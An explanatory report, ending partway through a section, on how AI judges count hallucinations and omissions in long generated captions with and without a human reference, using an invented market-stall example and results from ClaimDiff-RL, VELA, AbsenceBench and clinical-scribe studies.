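# Judging generated descriptions with and without a human reference: effects on the hallucinations and omissions found

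## Generated descriptions, their errors and what a judge can be shown

A generated description is a model's written account of what an image, video or document contains. The most studied kind is the image caption. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, write captions for image search, assistive tools and training text-to-image models. Checking captions by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge, which is a language or vision-language model that reads a description and reports its errors or scores it. They can show the judge the image alone or add a person's description of the same image, and this choice affects which errors the judge reports.

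Captions used to be one sentence long. The human captions in COCO, a standard collection of photographs with five such captions each, average about ten words (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*). Models now write far more. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports an average caption length of 83 for GPT-4o, 220 for GPT-5.4 and 362 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of how to train captioning models, asks for a single paragraph of 200 to 300 words. A reader who wants to know what is wrong with such a paragraph learns little from a verdict of "mostly right".

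### Claims, hallucinations and omissions

To find the errors, a judge needs units small enough to be plainly true or false. A claim is one statement about the source (the image, video or document described) that a reader can check by itself. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, split the caption "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" into six claims: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and she is on top of it. At that rate, a 250-word caption would hold about 150 claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls much the same unit an atomic fact, a short statement with a single piece of information, and *Painting with Words* (2025) calls it a primitive information unit.

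There is no agreed rule for how finely to split a description into claims. "A green awning" is one claim or two, depending on whether the awning and its colour count separately, so error counts are comparable only when the same procedure was used to split the descriptions. Simple counts also give every claim the same weight, which *OpenFActScore* lists among its assumptions, so a wrong number of people counts as much as a wrong shade of blue. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* instead grades errors on three levels of severity, with false statements the most severe, missing details next and lapses of style the least.

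The candidate is the machine-written description being judged. A hallucination is a claim in the candidate that the source contradicts or does not support. An omission is a fact in the source that the candidate should have stated but did not. No caption lists everything in a photograph, so what counts as an omission depends on what the caption should include. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) gives human raters some guidance on this. They deduct points for missing salient information, but not for missing details that a reader would assume anyway, such as the red of a double-decker bus. A caption loses points if it says that a woman is behind the counter of a donut shop but not that she is selling donuts.

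Researchers have paid much more attention to hallucinations than to omissions. Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission. He thinks this is a mistake, and his strongest evidence comes from medicine, not from captions. In an evaluation of model recommendations for 100 real medical cases, 23% of the cases received responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of these were omissions.

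### A market stall

From here on, this report uses an invented example, a photograph of a market stall that contains exactly twelve facts worth stating. The photograph is the source. A model has written one description of it, the candidate, and a person has written another, the reference.

| Statement | True of the photograph? | In the candidate? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The awning is green | yes | yes | yes |
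| The seller is a woman | yes | yes | yes |
| Oranges are on sale | yes | yes | yes |
| A customer is holding out a banknote | yes | yes | yes |
| The ground is wet | yes | yes | yes |
| The seller's apron is blue | yes | yes | no |
| A set of scales stands on the table | yes | yes | no |
| A handwritten sign gives the price | yes | no | yes |
| A boy is sitting on a crate | yes | no | yes |
| A flower stall stands next door | yes | no | no |
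| A church tower rises in the background | yes | no | no |
| Two of the crates are empty | yes | no | no |
| The seller is wearing a straw hat | no, she is bareheaded | yes | no |
| A bicycle is leaning against the stall | no, there is none | yes | no |
| A dog is lying under the table | no, it is a bag | no | yes |

The candidate makes nine claims. Seven are true; the hat and the bicycle are hallucinations. It omits five of the twelve facts, from the price sign down to the empty crates. The reference makes eight claims, and one of them is wrong, because the writer took a bag under the table for a dog. (The bag itself is not among the facts worth stating.)

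Five true claims appear in both texts. The candidate also has four extra details, meaning claims that the reference does not make. The apron and the scales are real, but the hat and the bicycle are not. None of the four contradicts the reference, which omits as many of the twelve facts as the candidate does.

### Precision and recall

Hallucinations lower a description's precision and omissions lower its recall. Both measures are fractions:

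precision = true claims in the candidate ÷ all claims in the candidate

recall = facts worth stating that the candidate contains ÷ all facts worth stating

The candidate's precision is 7/9, or 78%, and its recall is 7/12, or 58%. The human reference, judged against the photograph in the same way, has a precision of 7/8, or 88%, and the same recall. The claims used to calculate precision are taken from the candidate, but the list of facts needed for recall has to come from another source.

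Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) observe in *ARGUS*, a benchmark for video captions, that a model can avoid every falsehood by producing an empty string. That string would also omit all twelve facts about the stall. The caption "The awning is green" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 8%, while a caption with all twelve facts and twelve inventions would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. *FActScore* (2023), which scores long texts by the share of their atomic facts that a knowledge source supports, warns that its method measures only precision, so a model that writes fewer facts may score higher.

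Ye and colleagues note that captioning models in training may raise recall by writing overlong captions, or raise precision by cutting them short, so they penalise captions that are too long or too short relative to the reference. Length itself also seems to cause errors. The DatologyAI team (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, cite work in which a model writing a longer caption relies increasingly on its own earlier text and less on the image, and hallucinates more.

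Many authors combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The candidate's F1 score is 67%. A caption with only six claims, all true, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, which also gives an F1 score of 67%. The two scores are equal even though only the candidate mentions a bicycle that isn't in the picture. Which caption is better depends on the reader. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which people often preferred correctness to detail, and another which found that opinions varied among blind and low-vision users of social media. For a comparison of judges, it is safer to keep the two measures separate.

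### From word overlap to model judges

The first automatic measures used to score captions did not use the image. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE came from machine translation and summarisation, and they count the words and short phrases that a candidate shares with its references. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) adapted this idea to captions in *CIDEr*. Their measure compares sequences of one to four words, gives less weight to those that are common across the whole collection, and averages the candidate's similarity to each reference. They wanted to measure how close a caption was to what most people would write, so they collected 50 sentences for each image. Anderson and colleagues point out that measures based on shared words can score captions about a girl on a tennis court and a giraffe on a green field as similar if both contain "standing on top of a". Their own measure, SPICE, also does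 not use the image, but it converts the texts into sets of objects, attributes and relations and computes precision and recall over those. Across the entries to a 2015 captioning competition, SPICE correlated with human judgement at 0.88, against 0.43 for CIDEr.

CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues proposed in 2021, scores a caption against the image without using references. They argued that people need only the picture and the text to judge a caption. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, turns the image and the caption each into a list of numbers, or vector, and CLIPScore measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Reference-based metrics such as CIDEr became much less useful as captions grew longer. Sarto and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, has a CIDEr score of 69.6 when it describes COCO images briefly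 and 0.3 when it writes about 50 words, while its CLIPScore rises slightly. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) likewise calls CIDEr highly unreliable for detailed captions. However, a similarity score is a single number that doesn't identify a caption's errors. In *CLAIR* (2023), Chan, Petryk and colleagues instead asked a general language model for a rating from 0 to 100, with a reason. Some later judges, including the one in *ClaimDiff-RL*, check individual claims and list the errors they find.

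### What the judge sees

A judge that sees only the candidate description can grade its fluency, but can check its facts only if it gets information about the image some other way. In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide that information through multiple-choice questions. Models write the questions about each image in advance, 74 per image on average, and a language model then answers them from the caption alone. A correct answer suggests that the caption conveyed the fact, and the judge can choose "Uncertain" when the caption doesn't give the answer. Huang and colleagues describe the split between "Uncertain" and wrong answers as a proxy that depends on the judge.

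Judging is reference-free when the judge sees the candidate and the source but no reference. A vision-language model given the photograph can accept the apron and the scales and reject the hat and the bicycle, if it recognizes objects accurately enough. To report omissions, it must also decide for itself what a good caption would have included.

Judging is reference-anchored whenever the judge has a reference, whether or not it also has the source. Chan and colleagues give their judge only texts. Rawal and colleagues do the same, and their judge compares video captions with human ones without seeing the video. A judge given only the two texts about the market stall would notice that the candidate omits the price sign and the boy. It could not tell that the apron is real and the hat is invented, because the reference mentions neither, and it would have no basis for questioning the dog.

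A judge who has both the photograph and the reference can settle such cases by looking at the photograph. Some early evidence suggests that having both helps. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore, which uses the image but no references, on pairs of COCO captions in which one caption had a wrong noun phrase swapped in, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". It scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. A version that also uses references did so 91.0% of the time with one reference and 92.6% with four. The gain may not carry over to a 250-word paragraph, because these captions were short and came from the same pool as the references, which made the references unusually helpful.

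The judgment also depends heavily on how the judge uses the human reference. The judge may treat the reference as correct and complete, so that any departure from it is an error and the candidate is marked down for leaving out the dog. Or it may use the reference only to decide what to look for, then check the image. In that case it looks for a dog and finds that the photograph shows a bag. To measure the reference's effect, an experimenter would keep the images, the candidates and the judging model the same and remove only the reference.

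## What one judge found with and without a human reference

*ClaimDiff-RL*, a 2026 study of caption training, had one model judge captions of the same 160 images twice, once with a human-written caption of each image and once without. Without the human caption, the judge reported 36% fewer hallucinations and 45% fewer omissions. But the two runs also used different instructions, so the absence of the reference may not account for the whole difference.

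### The captions and the two prompts

The researchers chose 160 images from public benchmarks, with a balanced mix of subject areas, and people wrote the references. All the candidates came from one captioner, a Qwen model trained first on captions written by Gemini 3 Pro and then on Gemini's verdicts on the Qwen model's own captions. Gemini-3-Pro-preview was also the judge. The captioner's instructions covered subjects, numbers, colours, positions, lettering, camera angle, lighting, image quality, and even borders and watermarks. A paragraph that follows those instructions is likely to contain many details that the human writer left out.

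When the judge has the reference, it works in two steps. It first compares the two captions and sorts their differences into contradictions between them, extra details in the candidate, and missing facts, which the reference states and the candidate leaves out. The judge then turns to the image. For each contradiction and each extra detail, it decides whether the image supports the candidate's claim (verified), refutes it (false) or does not settle the matter (ambiguous). The prompt calls for strictness about contradictions and leniency about differences of wording. A fixed rule then converts the labels into error counts:

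| Difference between the captions | Verified | False | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | no error | hallucination | no error |
| Extra detail | no error | hallucination | no error |
| Missing fact | omission, without a check | omission, without a check | omission, without a check |

The judge therefore doesn't penalise the candidate for a true detail that the reference omits, or for a claim that correctly contradicts the reference. It also decides doubtful cases in the candidate's favour. It is not as lenient about missing facts, because it never checks them against the image.

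Without the reference, the judge looks for hallucinations and omissions in two separate tasks. To find hallucinations, it splits the whole candidate caption into single claims and checks each one against the image. It labels a claim a hallucination if the image does not support it, and "uncertain" if it cannot settle the claim. To find omissions, it writes a "concise checklist" of the visual facts that a good long caption should mention, then reports those that the candidate does not cover. The checklist should contain only clear and important facts, and the judge must not penalise the candidate for leaving out minor background details.

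The market stall example shows how the two procedures can give different results even if the judge perceives the image perfectly. With the reference, the judge would find no contradictions and four extra details. It would accept the apron and the scales and count the hat and the bicycle as hallucinations. It would also count three omissions: the price sign, the boy and a dog that isn't in the image. It would not consider the flower stall, the church tower or the empty crates, because neither caption mentions them. Without the reference, the same judge would check all nine claims and again find the hat and the bicycle. Its checklist would probably include the price sign and the boy, but not the tower and the flower stall, which are background, or the empty crates, which are a small detail. It would then report two omissions instead of three, a fall of a third, without having missed anything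 it was supposed to find.

### The error counts

| | With the reference | Without it | Fall | Fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 36% |
| Omissions per caption | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 45% |
| Captions with a hallucination, of 160 | 111 | 77 | 34 | 31% |

The captions were the same in both runs, so the lower counts without a reference do not mean better captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the lower counts to the judge having fewer points of comparison, "especially for omissions". Omissions did fall by a larger proportion, but hallucinations fell by more in absolute terms, 0.55 per caption against 0.36. Omissions' share of the reported errors hardly changed, at 34% with the reference and 31% without.

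Even the difference between the proportional falls, 45% for omissions and 36% for hallucinations, is uncertain, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. Multiplying the averages by 160 gives totals of about 243 and 155 hallucinations, and 128 and 70 omissions. If these totals were independent counts, each fall would be about four times its standard error, far more than chance would usually produce, but the gap between the two proportional falls would be less than one standard error. This calculation is rough. Errors cluster within captions, which adds uncertainty, but the judge saw the same captions twice, which removes some. Still, another 160 images could easily reverse the order of the two percentages, but would be much less likely to eliminate either fall.

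The last row of the table matters most for picking out clean captions. The judge reported no hallucinations in 49 of the 160 captions when it had the reference and in 83 when it didn't. The captions it flagged had about the same number of reported hallucinations in both runs, averaging 2.2 with the reference and 2.0 without.

The shift is also large compared with the differences between captioners that such counts normally measure. The researchers trained three versions of this captioner with different penalties for severe errors and judged them all with references. The versions averaged from 1.32 to 2.18 hallucinations and from 0.49 to 0.92 omissions. When judged without the reference, the captioner in the experiment had averages below both ranges, so counts from the two procedures cannot be compared.

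### Agreement between two judges

The researchers used GPT-5.2 as a second judge, under both prompts, on 480 captions from three versions of the captioner. They compared the two judges' error counts with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both judges put the captions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Captions from | Hallucinations, with reference | Hallucinations, without | Omissions, with reference | Omissions, without |
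|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three captioners | 0.537 | 0.377 | 0.334 | 0.284 |
| Captioner before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.419 | 0.372 | 0.302 |
| Captioner rewarded for beating its reference | 0.452 | 0.321 | 0.270 | 0.192 |
| Captioner penalised only for its own errors | 0.459 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.166 |

The error counts above are for the captioner rewarded for beating its reference. Agreement is higher when the judge has the reference, for every captioner and both kinds of error. Over all 480 captions, removing the reference lowers agreement by 0.160 for hallucinations and 0.050 for omissions.

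It is a little surprising that agreement on omissions did not fall the most without the reference, since a shared reference gives both judges the same list of facts to look for. This may be partly because the judges agreed so little on omissions to begin with. As a share of the starting level, the losses are nearly equal for the two captioners trained with reinforcement learning. One lost 29% for both kinds of error, and the other lost 44% for hallucinations and 42% for omissions. Only the captioner before reinforcement learning shows a clear difference, with losses of 36% for hallucinations and 19% for omissions. The pooled fall of 0.050 for omissions is also smaller than the fall for any single captioner. Pooled figures partly reflect agreement about which captioner makes more errors overall, which is weak evidence of whether the judges notice the same problems in a given caption.

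Some of the lost agreement may come from the shorter lists, because low counts can themselves reduce the correlation. If a judge reports an average of 0.44 omissions per caption, at least 56% of the captions must have none, and with that many ties there is little ranking left to compare. *ClaimDiff-RL* offers a similar explanation for the gap between captioners. Before reinforcement learning, the captioner makes more obvious errors, which both judges notice, and the errors that remain after training are subtler.

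People also agree less about omissions than about false statements, even when they share a reference. In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) had art history students read an expert's description of an artwork, then compare pairs of machine-written descriptions of the same work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students' agreement was 0.509 on which description had fewer mistakes and 0.409 on which had fewer omissions. The expert's description established what could be omitted, but the students still had to decide how much each omission mattered. The Gemini and GPT-5.2 counts don't weigh omissions by importance, so their low agreement on omissions needs another explanation, such as differences in how the reference was split into facts or in when a loose paraphrase was accepted as covering a fact.

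Higher agreement is only a modest point in favour of the reference, because judges can agree simply by sharing a source. Two judges who both read in the reference that a dog is lying under the table will both report that the candidate leaves the dog out, even though the reference is wrong.

### The expert audit

Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels on roughly 100 captions, including both hallucinations and missing facts. They found 87% of the labels correct, which leaves about 40 wrong.

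The experts checked each label against the image and the human caption, so the audit covers only reference-anchored judging. Nobody audited the reference-free lists this way, so the reference-free judge may have made fewer false reports as well as fewer reports overall. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives a single accuracy figure, 87%, for hallucination and omission labels together. A judge could reach that figure by being right about nearly all hallucinations and much less often about omissions, which is plausible given the low agreement on omissions.

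The audit also started from labels that the judge had already produced, so it could test whether reported errors were real but not how many errors the judge missed. To count those, the experts would have had to search the images and captions themselves.

Even so, the figure puts some limit on how much of the difference false alarms can explain. If 13% of the reported errors of each kind were false, the judge with the reference would still have found 1.32 real hallucinations and 0.70 real omissions per caption, more than the 0.97 and 0.44 it reported without one. But this calculation assumes that reports of the two kinds of error were equally reliable and that the audited captions were typical.

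### What changed besides the reference

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the threshold for an omission differs between the two conditions. With the reference, every fact that the person wrote down and the candidate left out counts as an omission, however small, whereas without it the judge writes a short checklist and ignores minor background details. A long human caption may contain many such details, so even a judge that followed both sets of instructions perfectly would probably report fewer omissions without the reference. The published figures do not separate this effect from that of the reference itself, so the 45% cannot be used to measure how much a reference helps a judge notice omissions.

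A second problem with the omission count is that the judge does not check missing facts against the image, so any mistake in the human caption can be counted as an omission in the candidate. The paper concludes that the reference is useful for suggesting claims to verify but should not serve as ground truth. The experiment follows that principle for contradictions and extra details, but it treats the human caption as correct when looking for missing facts. The average of 0.80 omissions therefore includes an unknown number of false ones. A later section discusses how a judge could check them.

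One difference between the prompts works in the opposite direction. With the reference, the judge gives each difference a single type, so a green awning described as red counts only as a contradiction. Without it, finding hallucinations and finding omissions are separate tasks, so the judge could mark the red awning as a hallucination and also report that the caption fails to mention the green one. Ananthram and colleagues told their raters to mentally correct small mistakes before looking for omissions, so as not to count the same error twice. Neither prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* contains this instruction. If double counting occurred mainly without the reference, it would have made the fall in omissions look smaller than it was.

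The fall in hallucinations may be the more interesting result because it is harder to attribute to the instructions. Without the reference, the judge had to check every claim in the caption. With it, the judge checked only the claims on which the two captions differed, so it would miss a falsehood that appeared in both. The reference-free definition is also, if anything, broader, since it counts a claim as a hallucination when the image fails to support it. Both differences should have led the judge to find more hallucinations without the reference, but it found fewer.

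One explanation is that a judge checking every claim in a long caption may pass quickly over the plausible ones, while a contradiction with the reference shows where to look. If the reference has three chairs and the candidate has four, the judge has a reason to count the chairs. But the prompt with the reference also includes an instruction to be strict about contradictions, and a judge that has just read a conflicting human account may accept it too readily. The published counts fit either explanation.

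The choice of captioner may have widened the gap. It was trained on Gemini's captions and then on Gemini's verdicts, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that Gemini has trouble detecting. A human caption would be especially useful for catching these errors, because people miss different things than Gemini does. A captioner from another developer might make mistakes that Gemini can detect without a reference. The researchers' own data could have helped test this explanation. Their agreement figures required error counts under both prompts from two judges for three captioners, which makes six comparisons with and without the reference. They report the average counts for only one.

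A clean comparison would give the judge the same instructions in both runs, such as the reference-free prompt, and show it the human caption in only one. In each run, the judge would split the generated caption into claims, write its checklist, and check every proposed omission against the image, using the same definition of a hallucination and the same rule about minor details. The difference between the two runs would be the effect of the reference. Comparing the new run with the reference to the published one would show how much the instructions had contributed. The experiment would also need captioners from several developers and a measure of uncertainty, which the researchers could get by repeatedly resampling the images.

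*ClaimDiff-RL* contains a pair of prompts that comes closer to this standard. For some training runs, the judge scored captions from 0 to 10 with or without a reference, using the same five criteria. The prompt with the reference mainly adds a warning that the reference may be incomplete or wrong. But with either prompt, the judge gives only a single score and doesn't list errors.

### Scores with and without references

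Other researchers have compared judges that give scores, usually by measuring how well the scores agree with human ratings. This is a different test from counting the errors a judge finds. If a judge without a reference overlooks a third of the errors in every caption, its scores will all be too high, but it may still rank the captions correctly, so a correlation with human ratings would not reveal the problem. A reference can also lengthen the list of errors but make the ranking worse. The results below can therefore show whether references help a judge tell better captions from worse ones, but they cannot confirm the counts in *ClaimDiff-RL*.

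The closest match in caption length comes from Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*. They collected captions from ten models, averaging 101 words, for images that already had human captions averaging 131 words. People rated each caption from 1 to 5 on several qualities, two of which roughly match the two kinds of error. Descriptiveness falls when a caption leaves things out, and relevance falls when it gets objects, attributes or relations wrong. GPT-4o then rated the captions with and without the human captions as references, five times each. Tong, He and colleagues (2025), in *G-VEval*, also used GPT-4o, on short captions of images and videos. Their judge explains its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 100. Both groups report Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, multiplied by 100 here. They use different variants and different ratings, so figures are comparable only within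 a row.

| Study and captions | Quality rated | Image or video only | With references added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuda and colleagues, long captions, test set A | descriptiveness | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| Matsuda and colleagues, long captions, test set B | descriptiveness | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Matsuda and colleagues, long captions, test set A | relevance | 36.8 | 26.2 |
| Matsuda and colleagues, long captions, test set B | relevance | 37.3 | 30.4 |
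| Tong and colleagues, short image captions, expert ratings | overall | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| Tong and colleagues, short image captions, crowd ratings | overall | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| Tong and colleagues, video captions | accuracy | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| Tong and colleagues, video captions | completeness | 49.7 | 57.6 |

For images, the references mostly did not help. On long captions, they lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people about relevance in both test sets, by 10.6 and 6.9 points. Agreement about descriptiveness fell in one test set and rose by 3.3 points in test set B. That gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.6), and the two test sets together contain only 206 captions. If references were valuable mainly for finding omissions, they should have improved agreement about descriptiveness, but they did not do so consistently.

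Matsuda and colleagues give an example of the leniency one would expect from the error counts. One caption described the main elements of a stadium but lacked the detail of the human caption. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave it 0.55 for descriptiveness, and GPT-4o without references gave it 0.8. A single example proves little, but it shows how a judge can overrate a caption that leaves things out and still do well on a measure of ranking.

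The comparison between judge and human also depends on what the human raters saw. Matsuda and colleagues had people rate each caption against the image. For descriptiveness, the raters also saw a version of the image with its objects marked, to help them decide how much detail to expect. They did not use the references, so a judge that relied on them was applying a standard the raters did not have. In *PoSh*, the students read the expert's description first and marked omissions by selecting words in it. A judge given the same description has an advantage in predicting those marks. In the study's main results, GPT-4o had the image and the reference, and GPT-5 had only the reference. Both predicted the students' judgements about mistakes better than those about omissions, with correlations of 0.484 against 0.380 for GPT-4o and 0.511 against 0.421 for GPT-5.

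A judge can learn to make better use of references. VELA, a metric that Matsuda and colleagues trained on human ratings, agreed more with people when it had references, for both descriptiveness and relevance and on both test sets. The largest gains were in test set B, where agreement rose from 46.4 to 54.0 for descriptiveness and from 44.4 to 52.3 for relevance. This is probably partly because VELA's language model does not receive the image, which enters only through a separate similarity measure, so the reference is the language model's only account of what the image contains. This design also makes VELA vulnerable to poor references. Of the 25 cases in which its scores were furthest from the human ratings, the researchers traced 12 to references that lacked detail or accuracy, and another 3 to relying on the reference over the image.

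Tong and colleagues explain their image results in a similar way. One candidate caption in their test data describes a man scaling a rock in the forest. The five references mention the man climbing, but none mentions the forest. This detail is true, but a judge that compares the caption with the references may still mark it down. Their prompt makes this more likely by telling the judge to reward a caption for including the essential information in the references and to penalise excess information. *ClaimDiff-RL* avoids the problem by checking each extra detail against the image.

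References helped much more on video. On 150 short clips, adding them raised agreement with experts by 6.1 points for accuracy and 7.9 for completeness. On a second, larger set of video captions, with one overall rating, the correlation rose from 39.4 without references to 44.9 with one reference and 48.1 with nine. Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *RIGEL*, found much the same with their own metric. In their tests, references made little difference on short image captions and lowered agreement slightly on one set, from 59.9 to 59.0. On two sets of video captions that test factual accuracy, references raised the correlation for whole paragraphs from 63.6 to 67.8 and from 55.0 to 65.4.

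In the video clips, the gain for completeness is larger than the gain for accuracy, both in points and in proportion, which fits the idea that references help most with omissions. But the judge in that experiment saw only the first, middle and last frames of each clip, joined into one picture. The people who wrote the references could describe what happened between those frames, and the judge had no other source for those events.

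## Why omissions need a list of facts from outside the description

Both error counts in *ClaimDiff-RL* fell when the judge lost the human caption, but there is a general reason to expect omissions to depend on such a text more than hallucinations do. The argument has four steps:

1. Finding an error takes a proposal and a verification. The judge has to think of a possible error, then check whether it is a real one.
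2. Every hallucination is a claim in the candidate, so a judge that goes through the candidate claim by claim will consider all of them.
3. An omission is a fact that the candidate does not contain. Going through the candidate will never turn one up.
4. The judge therefore needs another list, of facts that the candidate ought to contain. It can write one itself after studying the source, or take one from a reference.

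If this is right, a judge cannot report more real omissions than that list contains, however carefully it checks them.

Reiter draws much the same distinction. He writes that people usually detect hallucinations by splitting a text into facts and checking each one, but that to detect omissions they need a "gold standard" list of what the text should include. In translation, the source text can serve as the list, because a translation should keep everything. A summary, like a caption, leaves out most of its source, so somebody has to decide which facts matter. Reiter thinks that decision takes knowledge of the field and of the reader's needs, and in early 2026 he did not know how well a language model could make it.

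### Expected errors found

The number of real errors that a judge can expect to find is a sum over all the real errors in the candidate:

expected errors found = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the judge considers error i, and vᵢ is the chance that it then correctly judges i to be an error. The sum excludes false alarms because they are not real errors.

In the market stall example, the candidate has two hallucinations (the hat and the bicycle) and five omissions. Suppose v is 0.9 for all seven. A judge that checks all nine of the candidate's claims considers both hallucinations, so p is 1 for each. The reference mentions two of the omitted facts, the price sign and the boy. For a judge that works through the reference, p is 1 for those two and 0 for the flower stall, the church tower and the empty crates.

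Without the reference, a judge less thorough than the one imagined earlier might list only six facts: the green awning, the seller, the oranges, the customer's banknote, the scales and the price sign. The candidate mentions all of these except the price sign, so this judge would find one omission.

| Errors and where the judge looks for them | Real errors | Errors considered | Expected errors found |
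|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, from the candidate's nine claims | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Omissions, from the reference | 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Omissions, from the judge's own list of six | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |

Better checking would help the judge with the short list only a little. Raising v from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.1 to its expected count, while adding the boy to its list would add 0.9. This judge may be able to see the boy. If asked whether the photograph shows a boy on a crate and whether the caption mentions him, it would probably answer both questions correctly.

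In practice p is rarely exactly 0 or 1. A judge that reads a 250-word caption and gives one overall verdict may never consider the bicycle separately, which puts p below 1 for hallucinations too. A judge with a reference in its prompt may also skip some of the facts in it. Much of the evidence depends on whether the judge works through the list or only has it available.

### The judge's own list

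Language models are often better at judging whether an item belongs to a set than at listing the set. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task the models had to list all the words that fit, and in the other they had to judge each word separately. On an F1 scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 0.48 for its lists and 0.77 for its single judgements. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 and 0.93, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96. The models saw all 15 words in both tasks, so the lower list scores came from making the list and not from a lack of information.

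Reasoning nearly removed this gap. When GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.8 could think before answering, their lists scored 0.98 and 0.96, close to their single judgements. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra room to apply the rule to each word in turn. That requires a rule, and no such rule picks out the facts worth stating about a photograph. Their test on synonyms, in which a model had to list every word with a given meaning, might be a closer comparison. Qwen2.5-72B listed 58% of the words in the reference dictionary, while its single judgements scored 0.79. Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning on synonyms. When the task was writing tests for computer code, which also lacks a compact rule, reasoning helped Opus 4.8 a great deal but did not help GPT-5.1.

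Chen and colleagues also planted errors in finished lists and asked models to review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. They also objected to some correct lists. On the lists built from word rules, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate left 30 points for wrongly included items and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

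### Missing lines in AbsenceBench

A reference gives the judge a list of facts, but the judge still has to compare that list with the candidate. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of this task. Models received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and sets of code changes from GitHub. The original is in effect a perfect reference, because it contains every missing line and nothing false. A short program could get full marks by comparing the two texts.

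The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 42.0. To see whether omissions were the problem, Fu and colleagues gave three models a task in which the copy had extra lines instead of missing ones, at the same rate.

| Lines to find | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from poems | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
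| Added to poems | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Missing from code | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Added to code | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the added lines were about Harry Potter. A reader could spot them in an old poem or a block of code without looking at the original. Added lines that matched the style of the surrounding text would have been a fairer and probably harder test.

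Fu and colleagues think these models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which they relate each part of a text to other parts. A deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader. A judge of captions couldn't be given such markers anyway, because whoever placed them would already have to know what the caption left out.

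They also found that scores tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and numbers. This matters for judging captions because a good caption may have only one or two important omissions. Reasoning raised scores by only about 8% on average for the two models they tested with and without it, and it used about 8,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) per document.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning already scored 96.0 on number sequences, but no model scored above 40.0 on code, so the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of text.

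AbsenceBench is also an easy case in one respect, because the exact words of an omitted line are missing from the text. A caption can convey a fact in different words, so the judge has to decide whether "a cardboard price tag" covers "a handwritten sign gives the price". Fu and colleagues list among the limits of their test that the omissions are literal, and they expect less literal ones to be harder.

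### Missing facts in clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied omissions of this less literal kind in the notes of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. The judge reads the transcript, which is the source, and the note, which is the candidate, without a reference.

The researchers needed notes with one known error each. The clinicians' notes from their simulated consultations already had many errors, so they had a model list the facts that each transcript establishes and repaired each note until it matched the list. They then made flawed copies of the repaired notes. The main test set has 293 copies that each lack one fact and 202 that each contain one added or altered statement.

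Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. They therefore kept three kinds of omission. The fact is completely gone from 150 notes, a fragment of it remains in 86, and a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note in 57.

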